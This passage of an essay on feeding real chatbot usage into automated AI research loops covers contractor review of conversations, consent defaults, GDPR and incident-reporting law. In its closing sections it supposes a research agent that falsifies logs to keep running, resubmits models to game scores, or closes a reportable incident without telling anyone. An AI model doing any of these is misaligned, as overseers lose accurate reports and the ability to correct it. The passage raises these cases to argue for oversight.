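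International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily* reports that reviewers scored several versions of a reply from one to seven. They also saw a summary of the user's past interactions with ChatGPT, which sometimes included a location. They did not see usernames, and OpenAI said that a system called Privacy Filter removed details such as names, addresses and phone numbers. But the company acknowledged that the filter can miss unusual identifying details, particularly in short conversations. In some of the conversations, users had asked ChatGPT to keep what they said confidential.

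When 404 Media asked whether OpenAI had ever explicitly told users that contractors might read their prompts, OpenAI did not answer directly. After the story appeared, it pointed to a page on its website stating that people may review content to "improve model performance". The setting that makes conversations eligible for this review is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans.

Anthropic also uses human reviewers. According to The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*, a Russian-language account of the 404 Media story, Anthropic said it does this only for users who have opted to let it use their data to improve its models, and that it first removes account identifiers such as email addresses.

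A default setting and a page on a website are weak evidence that someone agreed to let a contractor read about their divorce. A developer could ask separately for permission to have people read conversations, and leave that permission off by default. Fewer users would agree, and those who did might differ from the rest. But their conversations might be enough to check the AI judge's accuracy, while privacy-preserving counts covered other users. People mentioned in a conversation, such as the user's husband, have no setting to change, which is another reason to keep human reading to a minimum.

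In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) adds a rule called purpose limitation. A company may collect personal data only for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and must not later use it in ways incompatible with them. To judge compatibility, the company must consider the link between the old and new purposes, the context, the sensitivity of the data, the possible consequences for people, and its safeguards.

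Repairing a fault in a chatbot is closely connected with providing the chatbot, so a developer can reasonably argue that the two purposes are compatible. The argument is weaker if the same agents also look for ways to increase subscriptions. The GDPR also makes allowances for scientific research, but a regulator might not accept that routine repairs to a commercial product qualify. Conversations about health, religion, politics or sex need a stronger legal basis, such as explicit consent.

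Aggregation doesn't remove these duties. Truly anonymous reports fall outside the GDPR, but the model that reads the conversations to produce them is processing personal data. A developer could record the purpose of every query and use software to block the results from being used for anything else. For example, an agent studying broken promises couldn't pass its findings to the advertising team or to staff who decide on account bans.

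### Which legal duties would reach the loop?

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and possible corrective measures without undue delay. Serious incidents include a death, serious harm to someone's health, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice sets reporting deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and in most cases calls for independent evaluators to test the models.

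Most findings from a usage-fed loop would not meet that definition. A false promise about a manuscript is a nuisance, and even a million of them probably wouldn't amount to a serious incident. But if a model confirmed a user's delusion and the user then died, the developer might have to report the case. A loop that reports only clusters could easily miss it, because one death will never reach a minimum cluster size. The developer therefore needs a separate way for families, doctors and its own staff to report a single case.

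The Act has further rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help employers choose whom to hire. When those rules take effect, providers will have to monitor how their systems perform after sale, and the first half of a usage-fed loop could help with that. The second half could cause difficulty because a substantial modification requires a new assessment of whether the system complies with the Act. A provider that retrains such a system every week would therefore need to plan the permitted changes in advance.

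California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to both the research agents and the product. Large developers must explain publicly how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Deception by a model counts as a critical incident if the model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A research agent that falsified its logs to keep the loop running might qualify, but one that resubmitted a model hoping to get a better score by chance almost certainly wouldn't. New York's RAISE Act, which takes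 effect in January 2027, shortens the reporting period to 72 hours.

SB 53 requires developers to disclose how far they use outside evaluators, but it does not require an independent audit. OpenAI connects its embedded assessments with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. In the United States, an outsider's access to a research loop fed by real-usage insights would therefore depend largely on what the developer chose to offer.

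OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out procedures for detecting, investigating and externally reporting critical safety incidents, and lists harmful manipulation and loss of control among its systemic risks. A research loop that uses real-usage data would have to send relevant findings to both the staff who run such procedures and the agents that make repairs. Otherwise, an agent might find evidence of a reportable incident, train a fix and close the case without telling anyone. A court might then have to decide whether a company has "discovered" something that only its agent has read. A developer can avoid that dispute by setting up the loop to alert a named person immediately about any possible incident.
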